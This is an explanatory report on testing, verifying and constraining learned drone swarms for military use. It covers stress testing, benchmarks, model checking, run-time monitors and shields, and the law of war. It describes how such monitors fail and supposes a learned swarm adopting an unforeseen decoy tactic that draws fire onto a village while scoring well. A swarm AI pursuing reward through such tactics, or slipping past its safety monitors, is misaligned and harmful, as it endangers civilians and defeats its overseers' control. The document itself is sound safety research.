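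Lee and colleagues used a search to find near-collisions in simulations of prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots about nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. They defined a near-collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. These aren't failure rates, because the aircraft started in positions likely to lead to trouble and the search then chose how the pilots flew. In a comparison with equal computing time for both methods, random sampling found no near-collisions.

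One of the three-aircraft failures is particularly relevant to swarms. ACAS X units coordinate in pairs, deciding which aircraft climbs and which descends. If an aircraft receives conflicting messages from two others, it normally stays level while the other two avoid it. The search found encounters in which all three aircraft received conflicting messages, followed the same vertical rate and kept converging. Tests with only two aircraft could not have revealed this problem, which the development team already knew about.

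The same method can compare two versions of a system. Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters for near-collisions that occurred with ACAS X but not with TCAS, the older system it was designed to replace. They found 28, and when they searched for the reverse, they found 39. In other simulation studies, the risk of a near-collision was 17% to 54% lower with ACAS X, so even a clearly safer system had failures that its predecessor avoided. Developers who retrain a swarm could run the same comparison to look for new failures that a better average can hide.

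Adaptive stress testing can't prove that a system is safe, because a search that finds no failure may have missed one. The result also depends on having a useful measure of how close the system came to failing. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, warn that without this measure, a learner that earns points for likely disturbances may choose only those and never find a failure. With an algorithm designed for difficult exploration, they found failures in a simulated road crossing without using the distance between the car and the pedestrian as a guide. Other learning methods could not solve the same scenarios. The choice of algorithm also mattered in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), where deep reinforcement learning found more likely failures than a tree search, and did so more efficiently.

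Someone also has to define failure for a swarm. If the definition covers only unsuccessful missions, the search won't find the decoy plan that draws shellfire onto a village, because that mission succeeds.

The probability term suits weather better than an enemy, who may choose an unusual move because the swarm handles it badly. To look for such weaknesses, testers can drop the term and train an opponent only to win, as researchers did against KataGo.

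### Finding where success turns into failure

Testers can also look for the boundary between conditions in which a system succeeds and those in which it fails. In *Adaptive generation of challenging scenarios for testing and evaluation of autonomous vehicles*, Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2018) used the results of earlier simulations to choose the next ones, concentrating on conditions where a small change makes a vehicle perform very differently.

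Suppose a swarm always finds the truck when every radio link works and never finds it when none do. Testers first cut 50% of the links. If the swarm succeeds, they try 75%, and if it fails, they try 25%. They keep halving the remaining range and can locate the boundary between success and failure to within one percentage point in seven missions. Trying every percentage would take about a hundred. In practice, a swarm near the boundary succeeds only some of the time, so each step would need many missions.

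An operator can use the result to avoid launching when jamming is likely to push the swarm past the boundary. An average over many conditions doesn't provide that information.

However, halving the range works only if there is a single boundary. Jiang's swarm did better as he cut more links, at least up to three quarters of them, so this search would have started from a false assumption. A learned policy could also fail in several separate parts of the range. Testers therefore need to run some missions far from the boundary they found.

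### Automatic fault-finding for swarm software

Software engineers often test programs by fuzzing, which means running them on many altered inputs and watching for failures. In a swarm, an altered input to one drone can cause another to fail, so testers have to decide which drones to disturb and which to watch. Twenty drones give 380 pairs of a disturbed drone and a watched one, counting both orders because drone A's effect on drone B may differ from B's effect on A.

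*Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) describes SwarmFuzzGraph, a tool that treats the swarm as a network, tests the most influential pairs of drones first, and then searches for a disturbance that exposes a fault. A map of influence between the drones raised the tool's success rate more than tenfold, and a guided search cut the running time to about a third of a random fuzzer's. However, the map works better for some patterns of connection between drones than for others.

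When fuzzing exposes a fault in hand-written software, a programmer can often find the rule responsible and change it. Developers usually try to fix a trained policy by training it further on the cases it failed. This can change the policy's behaviour in other situations, so they have to repeat tests the swarm had already passed. The new training may also cover the fault too narrowly, as KataGo's did when attackers used a slightly different ring.

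### Unfamiliar partners and opponents

A swarm can do very well with the partners it trained with and badly with any others. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents a set of tests for this problem, built at DeepMind. Melting Pot contains 21 simulated games for two to sixteen players, and about 85 test scenarios. In each scenario, the game stays the same but includes some players that the tested agents did not train with.

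Developers can train their agents in the game as much as they like, but never with the strangers, and the agents can't learn during the test. In some tests, most players are the agents being tested and a few are strangers, while in others one agent joins a group of strangers. To avoid writing the strangers by hand, Leibo and colleagues trained them too, with rewards that produced particular habits, such as cleaning a river only when others were cleaning it.

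One game is based on the stag hunt, a classic problem in game theory. Two players who both hunt stag do best, but a player who hunts stag while the other hunts hare gets little or nothing. Hunting hare pays less but is safer. Leibo and colleagues trained agents with the same algorithm in two ways, once with each agent earning its own reward and once with all agents sharing the total. Average scores were:

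| Other players in the test | Agents trained on shared reward | Agents trained on their own reward | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents they trained with | 41.6 | 29.5 | 1.2 |
| Seven strangers who mostly hunt stag | 16.4 | 34.1 | 2.7 |
| Seven strangers who mostly hunt hare | 2.4 | 26.4 | 1.3 |

A developer who looked only at training scores would have chosen the agents with shared reward, but these agents did little better than random among hare hunters. Leibo and colleagues explain that they had learned only to cooperate, so uncooperative players could exploit them. That can't be the whole explanation, because the agents also lost more than half their score among strangers who mostly hunted stag.

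This is a warning for swarm designers, because a shared reward is a natural choice for drones with a common goal. But in one game, where players had to keep a river clean so that berries could grow, only agents with shared reward learned to do significantly better than random.

Another Melting Pot test uses copies of one agent for every player. In a game about running chemical reactions, one group had an average score of 237.9 with its training partners and between 139 and 178 in four scenarios with unfamiliar agents, but only 1.5 in this test. The agents had specialised, and a team of identical specialists could hardly do the task. A swarm whose drones had learned different roles might have the same problem if the enemy shot down every drone that had learned a particular role.

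To estimate what was achievable in each scenario, Leibo and colleagues also trained "exploiters" directly against the strangers. In one team scenario of capture the flag, an exploiter averaged −1.8, while ordinary agents scored between −12.3 and −12.8. The exploiter still lost on average, but its score shows that it was possible to play much better than the ordinary agents had learned to by playing one another.

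The exploiters' advantage also shows why testers should keep some opponents secret from developers. Once developers train a swarm against a test opponent, a good score against that opponent no longer indicates how the swarm would do against an unfamiliar one. The same can happen without training if developers test repeatedly against one opponent and keep whichever version happens to beat it.

Melting Pot is only indirect evidence about military swarms because its games take place in small, two-dimensional worlds. Its tests also vary only the other agents that an agent meets. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) notes that the tests assume agents already know the physical environment. A swarm could therefore pass every such test with unfamiliar drones and still fail in unfamiliar terrain.

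### Cataloguing what a swarm can do

All these tests need a definition of success or failure. A catalogue of behaviours can help when testers don't yet know what to look for.

In *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors*, Mattson and Brown (2023) simulated 24 identical two-wheeled robots. In the simplest version, each robot has one sensor, which detects only whether another robot is straight ahead. Four numbers control the whole swarm: the left and right wheel speeds when the sensor detects a robot, and the two speeds when it doesn't. Different numbers make the robots gather, spread out, circle or follow the walls.

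To find as many behaviours as possible, Mattson and Brown used novelty search, which rewards a behaviour for being unlike those already found:

novelty(b) = (1/k) Σ dist(b, Aᵢ)

Here b is a list of numbers describing the new behaviour, and A₁ to A_k are the k most similar behaviours found so far. The program breeds new controllers from those with the highest novelty, then groups the results and shows one example from each group. A neural network produces the lists of numbers from images of the robots' paths, based partly on a person's judgement of which paths look alike.

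With a second sensor on each robot, the search found 6.1 distinct behaviours on average, compared with 5.1 for an earlier method that used descriptions handwritten by experts, and 4.4 for random controllers. The experiments also produced two behaviours that Mattson and Brown believe were previously unknown in such robots. In one, an outer ring of robots keeps an inner ring in place, and in the other, the robots circulate along a path with inward bends.

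The path with inward bends turned up once in 160 random samples, and Mattson and Brown's search never found it. The earlier method found it occasionally, though it found fewer behaviours overall. If 1 in 160 is the true frequency, random sampling would need about 480 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. These robots had only nine adjustable numbers, whereas a trained policy can have millions. Mattson and Brown think other interesting behaviours probably remain undiscovered.

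Mixed swarms, whose members don't all follow the same controller, can produce more behaviours than uniform ones. *Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots* (2023) reports 23 behaviours in mixed swarms.

These studies change the controller to see what a type of robot could do. To catalogue the behaviours of one frozen policy, testers would instead keep its weights fixed and change the missions. Novelty search could still help them choose missions, but the studies on these simple robots don't show how complete that catalogue would be.

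Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Rewards*, sorted behaviour using logs of what agents had done. For each run, their method learns a description of the group and one of each agent, and it places similar runs close together. It doesn't need the agents' weights or reward, or control of the simulator.

In a simple test, three agents could each earn reward by climbing any of three hills. Two training runs ended with similar total rewards, but the agents had gone to different hills. The method distinguished the two runs and also showed that one agent had behaved the same way in both. When applied to OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, it grouped them in a way that closely matched human experts' labels.

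Developers could use this method to check whether a retrained swarm with the same success rate flies differently from the old one, or whether drones behave in the field as they did in tests. But it can only sort behaviour that appears in the logs, and a person still has to judge whether the behaviour in each group is acceptable.

### From the simulator to the field

A simulator can run millions of missions, but the results may reflect its errors. In Mattson and Brown's simulator, robots that collided slid freely past each other. When Mattson and other researchers later built such robots, collisions often made it hard for the robots to move, which was the biggest obstacle to reproducing group behaviour.

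Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning*, describe a way to reduce the gap between simulated and real behaviour. They measured the real robots, put the measurements into the simulator and compared how the simulated and real robots behaved. When the behaviour differed, they improved either the simulator or the robots, whichever was easier. For instance, they fitted the robots with shields to reduce problems from collisions. They also deliberately made the simulated robots somewhat less capable than the real ones, so a behaviour that depends on perfect movement is less likely to succeed in the simulator.

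Controllers that made robots gather, circle or spread out in the corrected simulator worked without adjustment on eight real robots costing about $80 each. Behaviours from an uncorrected simulator were much less likely to work. The results are encouraging, but the robots moved on wheels and had a single yes-or-no sensor. Measuring how a drone responds to wind, jamming and other drones would be much harder, and an enemy's drones would usually not be available to measure.

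DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE), which included the AlphaDogfight Trials, took trained agents from simulation to real flight on the X-62A, a modified F-16. DARPA said in April 2024 that the team had made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, including dogfights with a crewed F-16. Over those flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the agents off, but according to DARPA they didn't need to during the dogfights.

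ACE is strong evidence that learned flying can work outside a simulator, but much weaker evidence that it is reliable. Even if one unchanged version had made all 21 flights without a failure, testers could conclude with 95% confidence only that it failed in fewer than about 13% of flights. But the team changed an average of nearly 5,000 lines of code per flight, so the flights did not all test the same version. The trials also involved only one learned aircraft at a time, with a person in the cockpit ready to take over. Small drones in a swarm have no room for safety pilots, although a safety crew on the ground can stop the test.

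Less information is public about trials of actual swarms. Crucible is a series of events under the Pentagon's Swarm Forge initiative. *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief AI office chose 25 companies from 133 submissions for an event at Camp Blanding, Florida, on 22–26 June. One of them was Scout AI, whose language models coordinated the staged strike on a truck. Some companies were to demonstrate their systems and others were to observe.

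The announcement was published before the event and didn't specify how success would be measured, how many flights were planned or how the systems' behaviour was produced. Five days of trials with soldiers and real equipment can expose awkward controls, failing radios and errors in a simulator, but they can't establish that serious failures are rare. Even if one system flew 500 missions that week without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.6% under the rule of three.

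### Official guidance on testing

In *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems for the Department of the Air Force* (2023), the US National Academies found that the Air Force still had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI-enabled systems, and recommended that it appoint a senior leader to take charge of testing. The Pentagon's February 2025 guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems during development treats testing as continuing throughout a system's life.

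Continued testing makes sense for a swarm whose developers retrain it, but it would be a lot of work. Repeating the 30,000-mission test for a new policy every week would take about 1.6 million simulated missions a year. Computers could run these fairly cheaply, but people would still have to keep the simulator up to date, review new behaviours and organise enough real flights to check the results, and the Pentagon has been cutting its testing staff.

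### Which test would find which failure

The failures in the earlier examples call for different tests:

| Failure | Test most likely to reveal it | When the test would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Drones from two training runs turn into each other's path | Flying drones from both runs in one team | Testers try each version only with its own copies |
| The swarm behaves strangely in snow | Winter flights, or simulation with realistic snow | The simulated snow affects the cameras differently from real snow |
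| An opponent finds a move that reliably defeats the swarm | Training an opponent against the frozen policy | The search ends too soon, or the simulated opponent can't make that move |
| A decoy draws fire onto a village | A behaviour catalogue, or stress testing that counts shells on houses as a failure | The simulator doesn't track where shells land |
| Two border patrols keep sending more drones | Tests against swarms that react, with a range of responses | The real neighbour reacts more strongly than any swarm in the tests |

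For the decoy, testers would probably need several methods in turn. A catalogue might first show them that one drone often flies towards the gun. They could then add the village and the path of each shell to the simulator, search for the most likely missions in which shells hit houses, and use random sampling to estimate how often this happens. But if reviewers think the flight towards the gun is a harmless detour, they have no reason to run the other tests.

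## Proofs and run-time limits on what a swarm may do

Tests reveal a harmful tactic only if the situation that triggers it comes up and someone recognises the harm. Engineers can also limit what a swarm can do without knowing its tactics. Suppose nobody can predict which way the valley drones will fly, but each one carries software that stops it at the edge of the valley. If that software works, no tactic can take a drone out of the valley, including tactics nobody has noticed.

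Engineers can then aim to bound a swarm's behaviour rather than forecast what it will probably do. A bound excludes some outcome in every case it covers. Engineers can try to prove before launch that the swarm's rules never lead to that outcome. They can also check each action during the mission and replace any that would break a limit.

### Checking every reachable state

Model checking uses a computer to prove a bound. An engineer writes a simplified model of the swarm, made up of a finite number of states and the possible moves between them, and specifies a property that should always hold, such as that two drones never occupy the same square. A program starts from the initial state and follows every possible move until it finds no new states. If the property fails somewhere, the program returns the moves that led there. If it never fails, the engineer has a proof about the model, which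 no number of successful simulations could provide.

The number of joint states multiplies with every added vehicle, so such checks soon become impractical. *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours* (2015) applied them to the alpha algorithm, in which a robot that loses contact with its neighbours turns back. The checks tested whether a disconnected swarm reconnects. With three robots, this property held on grids of 2 × 2, 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 squares but failed on a 5 × 5 grid. A developer who stopped at 4 × 4 would have been misled about the algorithm, even though all three proofs were correct. Each check could run for up to five days, and adding robots lengthened the checks more than enlarging the grid did.

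The results also depended on how the researchers simplified the algorithm. An earlier model of the same algorithm had produced different results, and the researchers had not settled whether either model was wrong.

### Proofs for swarms of any size

An armed force may launch 20 drones one day and 35 the next, and lose some on the way, so a proof that holds only for a swarm of three is of little use. Researchers therefore try to prove properties for swarms of any size. One method is to find a cut-off, a swarm size such that if the property holds for all swarms up to that size, it also holds for all larger ones.

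Suppose drones share a narrow corridor. Each drone is either outside or inside, they move one at a time, and a drone may enter only if the corridor is empty. Two drones have four possible combinations of positions. Starting with both outside, a model checker reaches every combination except the one with both inside.

For this rule, the cut-off is two, so checking two drones settles the question for a swarm of any size. If a larger swarm ever had two drones inside, one of them must have entered while the other was there. Those two could make the same moves without the rest of the swarm, because an absent drone can't block anyone. But the check of two drones, which covered four combinations, showed that they can't both get inside, so a larger swarm can't have two inside either.

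Now suppose a drone may also enter if another drone outside reports the corridor clear, whether or not the report is correct. With only two drones, they still never meet inside, because when one is inside, there is no other drone outside to send the second a report. With three, the third drone can wrongly report the corridor clear, and the second can enter while the first is still inside. Checking the rule with two drones would miss this failure, so engineers have to prove a cut-off for each kind of rule.

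Some properties hold only in larger swarms. An emergence threshold is the swarm size from which such a property always holds. Suppose drones space themselves evenly between a base and a target 900 metres apart, and their radios reach 200 metres. Three drones leave gaps of 225 metres, so the radio link fails. Four leave gaps of 180 metres, and every further drone shortens the gaps, so the threshold is four. An operator who wants the link to survive the loss of any one drone should launch at least five.

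The computer scientists Panagiotis Kouvaros and Alessio Lomuscio did much of the early work on such proofs for swarms, including two papers from 2015 that *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) cites. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) reports that they added faulty robots to a model of the alpha algorithm and found the ratio of faulty to working robots at which the swarm stopped meeting its requirements. The number of robots doesn't have to be known in advance to use their method.

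No program can find such proofs for every swarm. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) notes that the problem is undecidable in general, which means that no procedure gives the right answer in every case. If the number of agents is fixed and each has finitely many states, a computer can in principle check every combination. But a swarm with no maximum size can have unlimited memory. Its agents could each store one symbol and exchange messages so that together they run any computer program. Whether the swarm ever reaches a bad state would then depend on whether the program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine that for every program.

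The 2013 paper avoids this problem by restricting how agents interact, and gives a procedure that finds a cut-off within those restrictions. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) works backwards from the unsafe states to check whether any number of agents could reach them. Its example is a robot swarm attacking a position that a robot cannon protects. This method, too, always reaches an answer only under certain assumptions about the system.

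### Groups of neural-network agents

A trained policy is harder to verify than a rule with a few states. Many neural networks consist of units that pass on a positive signal and otherwise output zero. To prove something about a range of inputs, verification software has to account for which units could be on or off. If ten drones each have a network with 100 such units, and the proof covers five decisions by each drone, there are 5,000 on-or-off choices and up to 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ combinations. The software can rule out many of these at once, but the work still grows quickly with the number of drones, units and decisions.

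Engineers can make the task easier by using a network only for perception. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) describes 2020 work by Akintunde and colleagues on agents that combined neural perception with conventional control logic. The researchers turned questions about the group's behaviour over time into an optimisation problem that mixes yes-or-no choices with continuous numbers. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) covers agents with memory, whose actions can also depend on earlier observations.

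How large a group of neural-network agents engineers can verify depends on the size of the networks, the number of decisions and the property they want to prove. This research doesn't give a general figure for the largest group they could verify by 2026. A proof for a few agents with small networks would be weak evidence that anyone could produce one for fifty drones that steer by camera.

### A monitor between the policy and the motors

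With a run-time limit, engineers don't have to prove anything about the network. The limit works roughly like this:

1. The learned policy proposes an action, such as flying north at ten metres a second.
2. A monitor, which is a separate and much simpler program, calculates where the action could take the drone over the next few seconds.
3. If all those positions respect the limit, the drone carries out the action.
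4. If any of them doesn't, a simple fallback takes over, such as braking and hovering.
5. The monitor repeats the check, usually several times a second.

Engineers still have to show that the monitor's calculation covers everything the drone might do, and that the fallback works from any position where it takes over. If a drone needs twenty metres to stop, a monitor that reacts ten metres before a wall reacts too late.

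*Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) describes an outdoor test of a monitor on eight small quadcopters. Twice a second, each drone calculated a box containing every position it could reach in the next four seconds, allowing for GPS error, and broadcast the box to the others. If a drone's own box overlapped one it received, it braked and hovered until the ground station gave the all-clear. The team ordered all eight drones to the same point at the same altitude, and they stopped in time to avoid any collisions.

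Such trials are rare. Phillips and colleagues surveyed 330 recent papers on swarms and found that only 8% included an outdoor experiment and only 1% tested swarms of more than three drones outdoors. Their own drones flew a programmed tracking mission, so the trial didn't test the monitor with a learned policy.

Communication was the main weakness. On average, each drone received only about 60% of the messages it should have. If messages were lost independently, a drone would miss three in a row from a given neighbour 6.4% of the time, leaving it without an update for about a second and a half. Two drones flying towards each other, each at ten metres a second, would get 30 metres closer in that time. Interference can block many messages together, which would make long gaps more common. The drones' processors could in theory have handled a swarm of almost 4,000, but the radios would have become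 overloaded long before that.

A military designer would also have to decide what a drone does when it loses radio contact with a neighbour. If the drone brakes, an enemy can halt the swarm by jamming its radios, but if it flies on, it is no longer guaranteed to avoid a collision.

### Keeping two drones a set distance apart

A barrier condition acts earlier and more gently than emergency braking, by limiting how fast drones may approach a limit. Researchers had already applied such conditions to swarms in work that *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites. To keep two drones at least a distance d apart, engineers define

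h = |p₁ − p₂|² − d²

where p₁ and p₂ are the drones' positions. The value of h is positive when the drones are more than d apart and zero when they are exactly d apart. The monitor then requires that

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate of change of h, and α is a positive number that sets how quickly the drones may use up their margin. When h is large, it may fall quickly. When h reaches zero, it may not fall at all. If the drones start with a positive h and always obey the condition, h never drops below its starting value times e^(−αt), so they never come within d of each other.

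Suppose d is ten metres, α is 0.5 per second, and two drones 30 metres apart are flying straight at each other. Then h is 900 − 100 = 800, and its rate of change must be at least −400. If the drones are closing at c metres a second, h changes at a rate of −2 × 30 × c = −60c, so c can be at most 400/60, or about 6.7. If the policies propose five metres a second each, the drones would close at ten, and the monitor has to slow each of them to about 3.3. The permitted speed falls as they get closer:

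| Distance between the drones | h | Highest permitted closing speed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 800 | 6.7 m/s |
| 20 m | 300 | 3.8 m/s |
| 15 m | 125 | 2.1 m/s |
| 10 m | 0 | 0 m/s |

The calculation assumes that the drones know each other's current positions and can change speed immediately. If the positions are a second old and the drones are closing at 6.7 metres a second, they are now about 23 metres apart, and the highest permitted speed at that distance is 4.8 metres a second. Engineers therefore have to add a margin for delay, GPS error and braking.

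### Shields for several learners

A shield is a monitor that a computer derives from a formal rule. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) combined such a rule with a coarse model of the agents' surroundings. Their software found every state from which the agents could keep obeying the rule, whatever happened around them. The shield allows an action only if it leads to another of these states, so a safe action always remains available. When the shield intervenes, it changes as few agents' actions as possible.

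The researchers first tried to prevent collisions with penalties alone. With one learning algorithm, larger penalties didn't reliably stop collisions, and on two of four maps the agents learned not to pursue their targets, much as Jiang's drones learned to hover. Agents with shields had no collisions, even during training. In two navigation tasks with four agents, those trained without a shield had about 207 and 14,419 collisions over 20,000 practice missions.

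On the grid maps, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues couldn't build a single shield for a group of more than two agents. They divided each map into blocks and gave each block its own shield, which supervised whichever agents were there. Both shields had to approve any move between blocks. This made four agents manageable, but on one map with two agents the average reward fell from 74 with a single shield to 38 with several. On the other three maps the difference was small.

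Later researchers tried other ways to divide the work among shields. The 2023 paper on dynamic shielding describes shields that split and merge as agents move. Designers can also give each agent its own shield, which avoids central control but can forbid useful teamwork.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a minimal example of this problem. In a drone version, two drones can each wait or cross a gap, and the only danger is that both cross at once. If each drone's shield has to allow for anything the other might do, neither is ever allowed to cross. But if one drone's shield commits it to waiting, the other can cross safely.

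In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), agents can rely on one another's commitments only in a fixed order, with each commitment depending only on earlier ones. Adalat and colleagues allow commitments to depend on one another and have a computer certify the whole set, which they call a contract. In one of their six simulated tasks, two agents hold doors open while a third runs through. The third must always have a way back, so an independent shield keeps it out of the doorways altogether, but it can go through under a contract that keeps the others at the doors.

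### A bound for a swarm that keeps learning

Bychkov (2026), in *Bounded Coupled AI Learning Dynamics in Tri-Hierarchical Drone Swarms*, considers a swarm that keeps learning at three levels while in use. In his numerical example, each drone adjusts its own network 50 times a second by Hebbian learning, which changes the connections between units based on which ones are active together. Every two seconds, multi-agent reinforcement learning updates how the group coordinates. Every 20 seconds, a third process adjusts how the drones learn.

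Bychkov derives a limit on how much the drones' learning can disturb the signals used for coordination between two updates. He also shows that updates at the slowest level can't break the limits on the faster levels if each update is smaller than the remaining margin. His main result is that the swarm's shortfall from the best possible reward stays below a fixed number, however long it learns.

These results require software that caps every change to the drones' weights, and a learning rule that pulls large weights back towards zero. Small changes in weights must also cause only proportionately small changes in behaviour, and the three levels must learn at very different speeds. The results also hold only if a comparison with a fixed environment never understates the loss from changing signals. The analysis leaves out radio delays and enemy interference. The part of each network that handles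 danger is frozen, so its responses stay the same as at launch, but the proof doesn't show that those responses were right.

Bychkov calculates maximum shortfalls of 47, 75 and 129 points for swarms of 10, 30 and 100 drones. With his numbers, these limits don't rule out any possible shortfall, because he sets the largest reward or penalty at one point per step and counts ten steps, so any two policies can differ by at most 20 points. He describes the shortfall for 100 drones as 13% of the best reward, but this assumes that each drone can earn a point per step. The largest possible reward in his formula would then have to be 100 times as high, and most of the limit would grow with it. A cap on weight changes ten times as strict would reduce the limit for ten drones to about 13 points, which would rule out some shortfalls, but the drones would adapt more slowly.

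Bychkov put typical values into his formulas but did not simulate or fly the swarm. Even a tight bound of this kind would limit how much reward the swarm could lose but not which tactics it could use, so a decoy plan that earned a high reward would satisfy it.

### Limits that depend on recognition

Drones can measure separation and position fairly directly, but software has to recognise civilians before it can enforce a rule against harming them. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' shields use observations that a separate function derives from the state of the world. The proof that agents will obey a shield's rule assumes those observations are correct.

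Suppose a monitor blocks an attack whenever recognition software reports a civilian within 50 metres, and the software detects 95% of the civilians who are there. In 100 proposed attacks, each with one civilian within that distance, the monitor would on average block 95 and allow five, even though it applied its rule correctly every time.

Designers can replace some of these rules with measurable ones, such as a ban on attacks within 500 metres of a village. The drones then don't have to recognise anyone there, but the rule doesn't protect a farmer on a road further out. It also fails if false GPS signals make a drone miscalculate its position.

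A measurable limit must still cover the relevant harm. A ban on attacks near a village wouldn't have stopped the decoy in the earlier example, because it only drew enemy fire onto the village. A no-fly zone might have stopped it, but only if a designer had considered where the enemy's shells would land.

### Limits that block each other

Limits that are sensible individually can together stop a mission. Suppose drones must stay ten metres from one another and two metres from any wall, and two of them meet head-on at the same height in a canyon 12 metres wide. They can use only the middle eight metres, which is too narrow for them to pass each other ten metres apart. If both policies keep outputting commands to fly forward, the drones hover until their batteries run low, a situation engineers call deadlock. A monitor that checks only for rule violations won't detect it, because neither drone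 has broken a rule.

Robots can also keep moving without making progress, which engineers call livelock. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) reports that simulated robots were in avoidance states more often than in the states that advanced their task, and warns that this could lead to livelock. In a warehouse task that Adalat and colleagues simulated, an independent shield could leave a robot with no permitted action, because no action was safe against everything its neighbour might do.

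The fallback can also be dangerous. Hovering may suit a quadcopter over an empty field, but a fixed-wing drone can't hover, and a drone that stops near an air-defence gun is an easy target. An enemy who knew the separation rule could fly a few cheap drones into a swarm to make it brake. Designers could exempt enemy drones from the rule, but the monitor would then depend on recognising which drones were hostile.

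Engineers can resolve some conflicts by ranking the limits or deciding which drone gives way. In the canyon, the drone with the higher serial number could back out. But the engineers first have to foresee the conflict, or use a model checker to look for states in which no drone can proceed.

### Do people understand the rules?

A proof that a swarm obeys a rule helps only if the rule expresses what people want. Engineers often write such rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. For example, G[0,60](distance > 10) means that the distance stays above 10 from second 0 to second 60.

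*STL*, a 2023 study by Siu, Leahy and Mann at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, tested whether people could judge these rules. The researchers showed 62 people starting positions in a simulated game of capture the flag, along with rules for the blue team. Participants had to decide whether the rules were valid, meaning that every plan that followed them would win, whether no plan could satisfy them, or whether some permitted plans would let blue lose.

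On average, participants judged 45% of the cases correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing among the three answers would have given about 33%. But half the cases in the full set were valid, so always answering "valid" would have given about 50%.

Participants tended to approve rules whether or not they were valid. When the rules allowed blue to lose, participants misjudged them more often than not. This is the more dangerous mistake for a swarm, because the reviewer approves rules that permit the harm they were meant to prevent. Translating the formulas into English or showing them as decision trees didn't significantly improve accuracy, although participants preferred the English. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but the 13 most familiar with them were about as confident when wrong as when right.

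The experiment may understate how well trained reviewers would do, since the participants were new to the task and had no simulator to try the rules in. But the rules were short and the opponents never moved, so rules for a real swarm would probably be harder to judge. Siu and colleagues suggest showing example plans next to the rules, and asking people to choose between several sets of rules instead of approving one.

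### Letting learning choose only among human-written plays

Designers can go further by restricting a learned policy to a playbook, so that training determines only when to use each play. With eight plays, engineers have eight behaviours and 56 possible switches between them to examine, and the policy can't produce a manoeuvre outside the playbook.

The sequence of plays can still be surprising. A swarm that picks one of eight plays every minute for 20 minutes has more than 10¹⁸ possible sequences. If squads choose separately, they can also produce tactics that no single play contains. For example, one squad could advance on a gun while another waited and then slipped past, in effect using the first as a decoy. Designers can reduce this risk by having the whole swarm use one play at a time, though this makes it somewhat less flexible.

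How much performance the swarm loses depends on what the playbook leaves out. In the earlier decoy example, a swarm that could only search carefully would earn 10 points instead of 28. A commander who wanted decoys could have someone write a decoy play, with a rule about where the decoy may fly. A playbook can also outperform a poorly trained policy, as Jiang's hand-written rule did.

Adalat and colleagues studied a similar restriction. Their program certifies a library of contracts before training, then tries them out and favours those that earn the most reward. They proved that the best safe policy remains available if at least one contract in the library permits it. If none does, the swarm loses an amount of performance that depends on the library. For the largest tasks, the program considered up to 12,001 candidate contracts and certified up to 390, probably far more than people would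 write by hand.

Where independent shields were possible, agents using contracts earned more reward than agents using those shields, and came close to a centrally controlled team with a shield. Adalat and colleagues add that a stricter contract can sometimes help, because agents with fewer options may find it easier to learn to coordinate. But these were small simulated tasks, and a contract lets agents learn their own actions within its limits. A human-written play fixes much more of what they do, so it could reduce performance more, particularly when an enemy does something no play covers.

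## What law and military policy ask of weapons that cannot be fully predicted

Armed forces must follow the law of war, and many of its rules concern what an attacker expects before attacking. A swarm tactic that nobody foresaw can therefore cause legal problems even if the mission succeeds.

### The forecasts an attack requires

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts some of its rules as binding custom. Attackers may aim only at military targets, and may not use a weapon if they cannot limit its effects as the law requires. They must not attack if they should expect civilian harm excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also take feasible precautions, such as checking the target, and call off an attack once they learn it would break the rules.

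Lawyers judge these decisions by what the attacker knew or should have known at the time. An attack that happens to harm nobody can therefore still be unlawful, while one that kills civilians can be lawful if no reasonable commander would have expected them to be there.

Suppose a commander wants to send twelve armed drones against four rocket launchers in an orchard. Six people work at a farm 300 metres away. (This example is invented too.) The commander needs some forecasts much more than others:

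| Question about the attack | Does the commander need the answer before launch? |
|---|---|
| What kinds of object will the drones attack? | Yes, since the farm has tractors that might resemble launchers |
| Where could a stray weapon land, and who is likely to be there? | Yes, to estimate the harm to civilians |
| What could change between launch and attack? | Yes, since workers may walk into the orchard |
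| Which drone will hit which launcher? | No, if all the drones carry the same warhead |
| Which route will each drone take? | Only if some routes would endanger people |

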